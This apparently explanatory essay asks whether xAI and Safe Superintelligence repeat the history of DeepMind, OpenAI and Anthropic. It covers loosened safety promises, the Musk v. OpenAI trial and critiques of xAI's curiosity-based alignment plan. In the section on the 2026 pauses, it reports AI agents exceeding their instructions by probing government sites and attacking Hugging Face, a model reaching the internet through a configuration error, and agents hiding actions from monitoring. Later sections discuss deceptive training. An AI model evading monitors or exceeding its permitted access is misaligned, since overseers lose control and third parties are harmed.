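# xAI and Safe Superintelligence Inc.: do later safety-framed AI labs repeat the earlier pattern?

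## What did earlier safety-motivated AI labs promise, and what happened next?

xAI and Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) are two American companies that set out to build very powerful artificial intelligence and gave safety as a reason for doing so. Elon Musk, who also runs SpaceX and Tesla, founded xAI in 2023. It makes Grok, a chatbot, and the AI models behind it. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and it has changed its name twice since then. It became SpaceXAI on July 6, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October, a change that The Standard puts down to President Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced one goal and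 one product, a safe superintelligence.

Before Musk founded xAI and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, both helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not trust Google's DeepMind, then the leading lab. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, again for safety reasons.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an older and less ambitious goal, a system that can do most of the valuable work people do. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. The leading labs train frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Training them takes compute, the computing power of many thousands of specialised chips, mostly GPUs. Compute is very expensive, which explains much of what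 follows.

A safety-framed lab is a company that builds advanced AI and says it exists partly to make that AI safe, or safer than rivals would. Anthropic describes building a technology it fears as a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted by Lawfare. If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to people who care less about safety. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about Google six years earlier.

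### Six markers

The histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic share roughly the same six elements. A founder becomes afraid of AI and distrusts an existing lab. The new lab makes a structural promise, meaning a rule or governing body meant to hold even when there is financial pressure against it. The lab raises large sums for compute. It releases products and works faster on capabilities. It loosens the promise. People leave, and some of them start the next lab.

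| Marker | DeepMind, 2010 | OpenAI, 2015 | Anthropic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and distrust | Alarm, but no leading lab to distrust | Fear of Google and DeepMind | Safety-minded break from OpenAI |
| Structural promise | Ethics board, part of the 2014 sale to Google | Nonprofit control; Charter of 2018 | Benefit trust; 2023 commitment to pause if safeguards lag |
| Capital for compute | Google's money from 2014 | Investors from 2019, Microsoft above all | Private rounds, then an $81 billion share offering in 2026 |
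| Products and faster work | Gemini models, after a 2023 merger with Google Brain | GPT-3 (2020), ChatGPT (2022) | Claude, from 2023 |
| Loosened promise | Talks on independence failed in 2021 | Capped profit in 2019, conventional shares in 2025 | Pause commitment dropped in February 2026 |
| Departures that seed a lab | Mustafa Suleyman, to Inflection AI (2022) | Founders of Anthropic, xAI and SSI | No clear case |

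### DeepMind

DeepMind, the earliest of these labs, fits the pattern least well. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. But nobody was ahead of DeepMind when it started, so it meets only half of the first marker.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. It never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether the board did anything. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and set the combined lab to building the Gemini models used in Google's products. This history is probably better described as DeepMind failing to secure a firm promise than as anyone breaking one.

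In return, DeepMind got money. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, excluding compute, and guessed that they had since reached half a billion dollars a year. Google's parent company had reported profits of about $20 billion in 2016 and could easily cover that. Karpathy's figures are a competitor's estimate, but they were the ones OpenAI's founders had when they considered their own position.

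### OpenAI

Much more is on record about OpenAI, because its founders fell out. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that the company had betrayed its founding aims as a nonprofit (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). The suit made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets, including Karpathy's message. The collection has gaps because two parties to a lawsuit chose what to release, but the emails date from the time and were not written for the public.

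OpenAI's founders distrusted Google before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop AI from arriving and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". By February 2016 Musk was complaining of "extreme mental stress" over DeepMind and its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, also worried that Hassabis might end up with what they called an AGI dictatorship. The emails are good evidence of these fears but poor evidence of DeepMind's intentions. Nando de Freitas, who had reported to Hassabis, said in The Decoder (2024) that most of their claims about DeepMind are "absolute rubbish" and that Musk had abused the lab's openness.

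Altman's June 2015 plan was for a foundation to own the technology and for five people to decide how to use it for the good of the world. Researchers would have a financial upside unconnected to what they built. In November he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. That December, three days before the public announcement, Musk and Altman drafted opening paragraphs that described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

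OpenAI also presented itself as open, but its founders were less committed to openness than outsiders supposed. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as AGI came nearer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and perhaps the medium term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

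OpenAI then needed more money for compute. Musk had insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the smallest cluster of chips a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger, because researchers had learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors. A month later he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that AGI would need somewhat under $10 billion of hardware. Brockman reported that same week that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

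By the summer of 2017 all three were designing a company, but the talks broke down over who would control it. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the equity, by Brockman's account. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his share of the votes to fall to about a quarter as the board grew. On September 20 Sutskever sent an email, also signed by Brockman, saying that this structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent that. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he wanted, and admitted that the prospect of their own financial returns had kept them quiet until then. Musk replied nine minutes later, calling the email "the final straw" and saying he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm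 commitment to stay.

In the 2017 exchange, Sutskever argued to Musk that one person should not control a lab of this kind. Musk later founded xAI, and Sutskever co-founded SSI.

OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for another year and a half. In January 2018, Musk told the others that they were on a path of "certain failure relative to Google" and forwarded Karpathy's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla. He left the board in February. In April, OpenAI adopted its Charter, a statement of principles in which it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to AGI first. In the draft, a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also committed in the draft to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, reasoning that policy work and safety advocacy alone would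 not be enough. This commitment gave OpenAI a standing reason to go faster, even though the document was meant to restrain it.

In December 2018 Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Three months later OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" arm. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in charge. Only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The draft announcement described work on new technology, "not commercial products". Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose that directors must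 weigh. The change removed the cap on profits, and the nonprofit kept a minority stake and the power to appoint the board.

Musk has called this history a "bait and switch". That is hard to accept in full, because his own emails show that he favoured a for-profit under his control, and then a merger with Tesla, well before Altman found outside investors. Altman told him in 2022 that the capital required had left no alternative. The evidence from 2017 and 2018 mostly supports Altman, since everyone involved had concluded that donations would not buy enough computers. But that does not mean each later step was equally necessary. The need for billions in 2019 explains the capped-profit structure better than it explains removing the cap six years later.

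OpenAI also repeatedly lost people who went on to start competing labs. Dario Amodei led the group that left to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. In March 2024, Sutskever signed an OpenAI blog post complaining that Musk had "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us". Sutskever left that May, six months after he and other directors tried and failed to remove Altman, and by the end of June he had announced Safe Superintelligence Inc.

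### Anthropic

Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts that Amodei led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI before breaking away. The distrust behind Anthropic's founding is less well documented than in OpenAI's case because there is no court file of founding emails. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company was founded on the theory that if it built AI carefully and did well commercially, others would copy its methods, and the whole industry would pose less risk than if the company did not exist. He calls this a "race to the top".

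Anthropic made more elaborate structural promises. It set itself up as a public benefit corporation and created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and elect part of the board. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model passes a limit. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

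Big Technology reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from nothing in 2021 to $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion that July, most of it from other businesses that build on its models. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed its shares in the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The same report covers a study in which researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. They attributed much of the gain to help from AI itself. Amodei says a leading company pulls others upward with more force, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

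On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version that dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, the capability limits had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared before they ended. Second, governments had not responded as the company had hoped. Third, no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model's files against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". An executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor repeats, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

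The third version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a published roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as nonbinding and will grade itself on, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. That is more disclosure than before. Anthropic also credits the old policy with forcing it to build filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. But competition was obviously likely in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would mean falling behind, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation approached.

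### The pauses of 2026

The shift from safety promises to products was clear through February 2026 but became less so later that year. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI temporarily halted development of its models. It halted development again in late September. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal government websites had gone beyond their instructions, and that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause instead to a research model that had exploited a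 configuration error to reach the internet.

Training restarted on October 1, less than a week after the announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI cut the training environment off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of it. The agents found previously unknown flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found other flaws, including one that let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the holes affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and asked for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage.

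Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model. Amodei announced on November 30 that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November, or later if the safety work was not good enough by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and safety. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

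Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* scornfully objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company had already told prospective shareholders in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. The post concedes that a date probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also mentions a delay that set Anthropic back more but got less attention. By Amodei's account, the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and gave up much of a lead of several months.

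These decisions are evidence against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety. But the managers who made them could have decided otherwise and can reverse them at any time. Unlike rules adopted in advance, such decisions leave the public relying on the judgement of whoever is in charge, which the ethics boards, charters and trusts were meant to prevent.

### A kinder reading

A rough test of Amodei's theory that a safety-framed lab can change what other companies do is whether those companies have copied anything, and they have. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. By Amodei's account, which is the only evidence for this, he also asks new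 recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice.

The labs also produced research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly worked out how to train an AI system on human choices between pairs of its attempts, and developers across the industry came to use the method to make models follow instructions. This alignment research also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Much of the work in this field likewise contributes to both safety and commercial products.

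The practices that spread are narrower than what the labs first promised, though. According to Anthropic's summary, the new laws require developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's original promise to stop went further, but Anthropic has since dropped it. Anthropic's example may also do harm. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere but that their company still "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic draws rivals toward better practices but says it also draws them toward superintelligence. The trade looks bad to him because he considers the practices far from adequate.

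### Three cases

The histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence for a general rule because there are only three and they are not independent. OpenAI's founders defined their lab against DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and all three companies faced the same rise in the price of compute over the same years. The markers were also chosen after the events, and anyone who looks for common features in three company histories will find some. A small lab that kept every promise but ran out of money and closed would also be missing from the histories that people read.

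The six markers also don't carry equal weight. Almost every successful AI company has raised large sums and released products, whether or not its founders ever mentioned safety, and researchers leave to start rivals throughout the industry. When a new lab does these things, it is weak evidence that the lab is repeating the earlier pattern. Stronger evidence comes from whether the lab makes a promise specific enough to break, and what it does when keeping that promise requires a sacrifice.

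The emails suggest that OpenAI's founders moved away from a nonprofit structure because they concluded that donations could not pay for the computers. If lack of money is usually the cause, a lab might avoid the same outcome with a founder rich enough to fund it himself, or with investors willing to wait years while it sells nothing. Musk was rich enough when he founded xAI, and Sutskever looked for patient investors for Safe Superintelligence.

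## Why did Musk found xAI, and how was truth-seeking supposed to make AI safe?

In March 2023 Musk registered an AI company and signed a letter asking AI companies to pause. The Nevada filing for X.AI Corp. is dated March 9 and lists Musk as director and his longtime adviser Jared Birchall as secretary, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press story. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out on March 22. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A week later it had more than 1,100 signatures, and Kahn (2023) named Musk among the prominent signatories. Few readers probably knew that he had his own lab, because the filing surfaced only on April 14, according to IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms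 X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023).

In an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox News broadcast on April 17, Musk said he would build "TruthGPT", an alternative to ChatGPT that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. He launched xAI publicly on July 12 and introduced its founding team two days later in a live audio discussion on Twitter, which he owned. *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, a page with a transcript of the discussion, notes that team members had backgrounds at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Tesla. Like Anthropic, xAI started with people who had worked at the labs it would compete with.

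The timing leaves Musk open to the charge that he wanted his rivals to stand still while he caught up. xAI was two weeks old and had nothing close to GPT-4, so a six-month pause would have done it no harm but set OpenAI back considerably. On the day xAI launched, Musk told two members of Congress that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way", NBC San Diego reported. Both accounts fit the facts. Someone who sincerely wanted everyone to stop, but expected that nobody would, might well sign the letter and prepare a company in the same month. The signature is weak evidence about his motives either way, because signing required no sacrifice from him.

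### Fear, rivalry and politics

Musk's fear of AI is much older than xAI. He expressed it in emails about DeepMind in 2016, when he had no quarrel with OpenAI. Fortune reported that when he testified against OpenAI in April 2026, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all". He traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who cares more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he also testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* mentions that Musk told the same story on Twitter in April 2023, so he did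 not invent it for the trial, but he is still the only source for it.

Musk was equally open about rivalry. In the July 2023 discussion, he said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). He had told Carlson that Google and OpenAI were the main players and that the world needed a third option, Gizmodo reported. In a February tweet quoted by Pirate Wires, he had complained that OpenAI, which he had meant as a counterweight to Google, was now a closed, profit-maximising company effectively controlled by Microsoft. Wanting to compete does not rule out caring about safety, as OpenAI's founding shows. But Savitt suggested at the trial that Musk's safety concerns grew whenever someone else was in charge, and the failed 2017 talks over who would control OpenAI support him.

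Musk's political complaint developed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. At first he called the chatbot "scary good" and complained that the news media were ignoring it because it was "not a far left cause". By April 2023 he was telling Carlson that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, and he accused the company of "training the AI to lie". Musk also regards this as a safety problem, because he thinks a model that has learned to say false things is dangerous, so it is hard to separate his politics from his fear. A critic can say that he presented a grievance about "woke" chatbots as concern for humanity, but Musk can answer that the bias is itself a danger.

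All three motives were probably real. Fear explains why Musk cares about AI at all, but he had been afraid for most of a decade, so it does not explain very well why he started a company in 2023. By then OpenAI had a close alliance with Microsoft and a hit chatbot whose politics he disliked. ChatGPT's success arguably made the danger more urgent too, but someone moved only by fear could, for example, have paid for safety research or campaigned for the pause Musk had just endorsed, instead of building a competitor.

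### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's motives were examined under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, on April 28, 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning OpenAI toward profit, and of enriching themselves unjustly. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that the suit was meant to slow its growth and help xAI.

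Musk's testimony about profit did the most damage to the case for xAI. Questioned by his own lawyer, he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that, when questioned by Savitt, Musk then said for-profit status "creates some safety risk" for an AI company and agreed that xAI suffered from that risk.

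Musk said repeatedly that he did not object to for-profit AI companies, only to people turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". That is a coherent complaint about charities, but it does not address the safety of xAI, which Musk set up for profit from the beginning and which therefore carries the risk he described. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers raised a similar problem with the lawyers before the jury came in, observing that Musk was creating a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

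Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety work. Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe. When asked about OpenAI's "safety card", he smiled and replied, "Why would it be a card?" The term is an informal name for OpenAI's system card, which describes a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests. xAI has its own equivalent, which it calls a model card. Musk may have been joking, since he spent much of the day sparring with Savitt, but an answer about OpenAI's tests would have helped his case more.

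*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that nine jurors deliberated for two hours on May 18 and decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late, after a three-year time limit had run out. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and no court has found that its conversion was proper.

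Musk's claim about a broken promise has stalled, but the litigation over competition continues. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis that follows the case into August 2026, says that the day after the verdict Musk's side asked for a separate final judgment so that it could appeal at once. The court had not granted one, and Musk had not filed an appeal. He and xAI are still pressing antitrust claims that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors by discouraging investors from backing them and by making exclusive deals over technology and compute. In June the judge expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has brought counterclaims, which Musk and xAI deny, and on July 1 the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate, MLex (2026) reported. xAI has also appealed against the dismissal of a separate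 suit that accused OpenAI of misappropriating its trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### A safety lab in OpenAI's sense?

xAI counts as a safety-framed lab, and even a critic of Musk's plan, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote that Musk seemed very concerned about alignment. But xAI differed from the early OpenAI in where it put its promise. OpenAI's founders tried to restrain whoever would own AGI, themselves included. Musk's public case for xAI in 2023 was about the character of the AI. He said little about restraining the people who ran the company, and xAI's website announced that it would work closely with Twitter, Tesla and other companies, according to Fortune.

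OpenAI's founders also had mixed motives, and their structure did not last, so this doesn't prove that Musk cared less than they did. But it does mean that xAI's claim to be safer depended heavily on one argument, that a curious AI would protect people. If that argument is wrong, the company Musk described in 2023 was another well-connected competitor whose founder worried about AI.

### The truth-seeking plan

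Musk set out the argument several times between April and July 2023, always briefly. In the transcript that Readwise hosts, he says that the safest way to build an AI is to make one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Filling in the steps he left unstated gives the following:

1. Developers can train an AI to be maximally curious and truth-seeking.
2. Such an AI will want to understand the universe more than it wants anything else.
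3. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
4. An AI that wants to understand the universe will preserve the interesting things in it.
5. Therefore, such an AI will preserve humanity.

To support the claim about humanity, Musk said that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He added that all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids together are probably less interesting than humanity, according to CMSWire.

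He also claimed that training an AI to say false things, or to follow a moral code its makers have chosen, is itself dangerous. This is mainly an argument against how other labs train their models. Either this claim or his claim that an AI's curiosity would protect people could be true without the other.

### Knowing the truth and wanting the good

Knowing the truth does not determine what anyone does with it. A poisoner and a doctor can share the same correct beliefs about arsenic. An AI could understand human suffering perfectly and be indifferent to it, or see it as a good subject for study. The plan probably appeals to people partly because "truth-seeking" sounds like a moral quality.

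One reply is that some moral claims may be true, so an AI looking for truth would discover them along with the laws of physics. Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist. Even if they do, the AI would also have to act on them, and people often do things they know are wrong. Musk's argument does not need moral truths. He wanted to avoid programming morality because, as he put it, "you have to ask whose morality". His AI would leave people alive because they interest it, so his plan relies on interest where other plans rely on kindness.

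### Being interesting is poor protection

Alexander objected to this step a few days after the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well as a result.

Even if humanity were the most interesting thing the AI knew about, it might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable for comparison. It might also lose interest. Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments once they knew. Leaving human society alone may not be an efficient way to learn about it, since an AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the principles and run simulations of everyone else. The AI might also find something more interesting than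 humans, such as a species it designed itself.

An AI that valued knowledge about humanity could still produce any of these outcomes. Musk compared humanity with nothing, or with bare rock, and humanity is easily the more interesting of the two, but a superintelligence would be choosing among everything it could do with the same matter and energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, make this point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy and free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

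A curious AI might still protect what it studies, as biologists often fight to save a rare species. But the biologists usually love the animals as well as being curious about them, and a few captive specimens would be enough for much research. An AI with a solar system's resources would also lose little by leaving Earth alone, but that is reassuring only if the AI is moderately curious. Musk asked for a "maximally" curious AI, which would have a use for every planet, including Earth, so by this argument maximal curiosity would make the AI less safe than moderate curiosity.

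Even if Musk is right about curiosity, his argument supports a much weaker conclusion than the one he needs. It implies that a curious superintelligence would have a reason to keep some humans, or detailed records of them, for as long as they had something left to teach it, but not that those humans would have a say in how they live.

### Putting curiosity into a machine

Whether anyone could build such an AI is a separate question. Developers shape a model's goals through reinforcement learning, rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour over many rounds, rather than writing the goals in code. The model ends up with whatever dispositions produced the rewarded behaviour. Many different dispositions can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later.

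Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, finding lost Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its trainers would see the same admirable explorer whichever of several goals it actually had. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and the surest way to achieve that is to empty the solar system. It might be curious about people who exist but not about people who don't exist yet, and so forbid anyone to have children. Or it might measure interest by complexity, and so find random noise more interesting than humanity.

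He says this problem is no worse for Musk than for other labs, but he thinks the choice of curiosity makes it harder to solve in practice. Companies can spend years testing an order-following AI on office work and correcting its mistakes before anyone builds a superintelligence. It is less clear what everyday job a maximally curious AI would do. Many researchers also hope slightly superhuman systems will help with alignment, but a curious system might prefer to study something else, such as insects. Small errors in the AI's goal may also be unusually harmful, since a slightly wrong kind of curiosity can lead to vivisection.

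Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan has already failed in public. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". They say this happened because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. The episode shows that xAI could not predict what its instruction would do, but it is weaker evidence about a future superintelligence. One reason is that, according to Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, how an AI talks when it is "young" has little bearing on what it will pursue once it becomes far more intelligent.

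Alexander preferred an AI that follows orders. Musk could tell such an AI to try being curious, then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. If he made curiosity its basic goal, he could not take the decision back. This is a strong argument, but an obedient superintelligence gives enormous power to whoever issues the orders, which is what Sutskever and Brockman had feared about Musk in 2017. Alexander credits Musk with not wanting to be a dictator but points out that if Musk gave the AI its own goal, he would still be choosing that goal for everyone, without a way to revise it.

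### Does training an AI to lie make it dangerous?

Musk explained this danger with the "Waluigi" problem, named after the villainous double of the Nintendo character Luigi. On this view, a developer who trains a model to play a good character with a moral code also teaches it everything it needs to play the opposite character, so a small disturbance could flip it from one to the other.

Alexander doubted that the Waluigi problem, in which training an AI to have a quality also creates its opposite, happens much. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism, and it refused when he tried to lead it by degrees into praising Hitler. He had never seen the training cause it to flip to the opposite view. This was an informal trial of a 2023 chatbot, so it cannot rule out the effect in other models. His other objection, which does not depend on the trial, was that the problem would threaten Musk's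 plan as much as anybody else's, because training an AI to be curious would also create an incurious one that prefers dull moon rocks to cities.

A more plausible version of the worry is that developers who reward a model for asserting things it internally represents as false teach it to separate what it says from what it has worked out. Such a model would be harder to supervise, because people rely on its reports to find out what it is doing. But "politically correct" training often produces refusals, evasions and heavy qualification, which are not lies. Yudkowsky and Soares call Musk's complaint real and accept that companies' efforts to avoid offending users make AIs mealy-mouthed and may bias some answers. They deny that fixing this would have much effect on a superintelligence's goals.

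xAI's own practice is hard to square with the stronger claim. During the trial Musk admitted that xAI had to some extent "distilled" OpenAI's models, Semafor reported, which means that it used their output to help train its own. If OpenAI was training its AI to lie, xAI was taking lessons from it. And when Savitt suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material, Musk answered that reading such things does not make the reader racist or sexist. He could consistently say that rewarding a model for repeating a falsehood is worse than merely showing it one. But then what matters is which behaviour the developer rewards, and developers at every lab, xAI included, have to make that choice with some view of what a good answer looks like.

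### The best case for the plan

Musk offered his idea only as the best he could come up with, and Alexander allowed that it might be a first draft or one part of a larger plan. The idea also responds to a serious worry, that a company that fixes its own values in a superintelligence could end moral progress. Alexander found it creepy that labs were writing one culture's morality into their systems. He would eventually like an AI that can reason about morality and improve on its makers' beliefs. A commitment to truth would surely be part of that.

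An obvious fix is to give the AI other goals besides truth, such as a love of beauty or care for humanity. A love of beauty wouldn't help much, because an empty planet can be beautiful. Care for humanity would help a great deal if developers could instil it reliably, but then that care, rather than curiosity, would be protecting people. Somebody would also have to decide what caring for humanity involves, such as whether it means respecting people's choices or overriding the harmful ones. That brings back the question of whose morality to use, which Musk had hoped to avoid.

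The most defensible part of the plan is honesty, which Musk does not distinguish from curiosity. Curiosity is wanting to find things out, and honesty is reporting them accurately. An AI can have either without the other. Musk said in July 2023 that xAI's system should aspire to the truth "with acknowledged error", and a model that accurately reports its beliefs, confidence and plans would be easier to correct, whatever its other goals. That is far from a guarantee that a superintelligence would spare humanity, but people can check honesty in the chatbots they already use, whereas nobody can test, until a superintelligence exists, whether it would find humans interesting enough to keep.

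## Has Grok turned out to be truthful?

When xAI released its model Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The phrase combines three separate properties, which are accuracy, honesty and independence from the owner. A chatbot is accurate if what it states is correct. It is honest if it states what it believes, which in practice means the answer it gives when nothing pushes it toward a different one. It is independent if its answers don't favor what its owner wants to hear. An honest chatbot can be badly misinformed, and a company can slant a chatbot's answers about immigration while leaving it reliable on chemistry.

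### How a value becomes an answer

Developers first train a model to predict text, from which it picks up facts, mistakes and opinions. Further training shapes how it replies. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and reinforcement learning, which uses scores from people and other AI systems. For bad behaviour such as deception, xAI has a language model judge how serious the behaviour is and lowers the reward to match. The training therefore rewards Grok for answers that look truthful to a grader, and if the grader has a political leaning, it can pass that leaning on to Grok.

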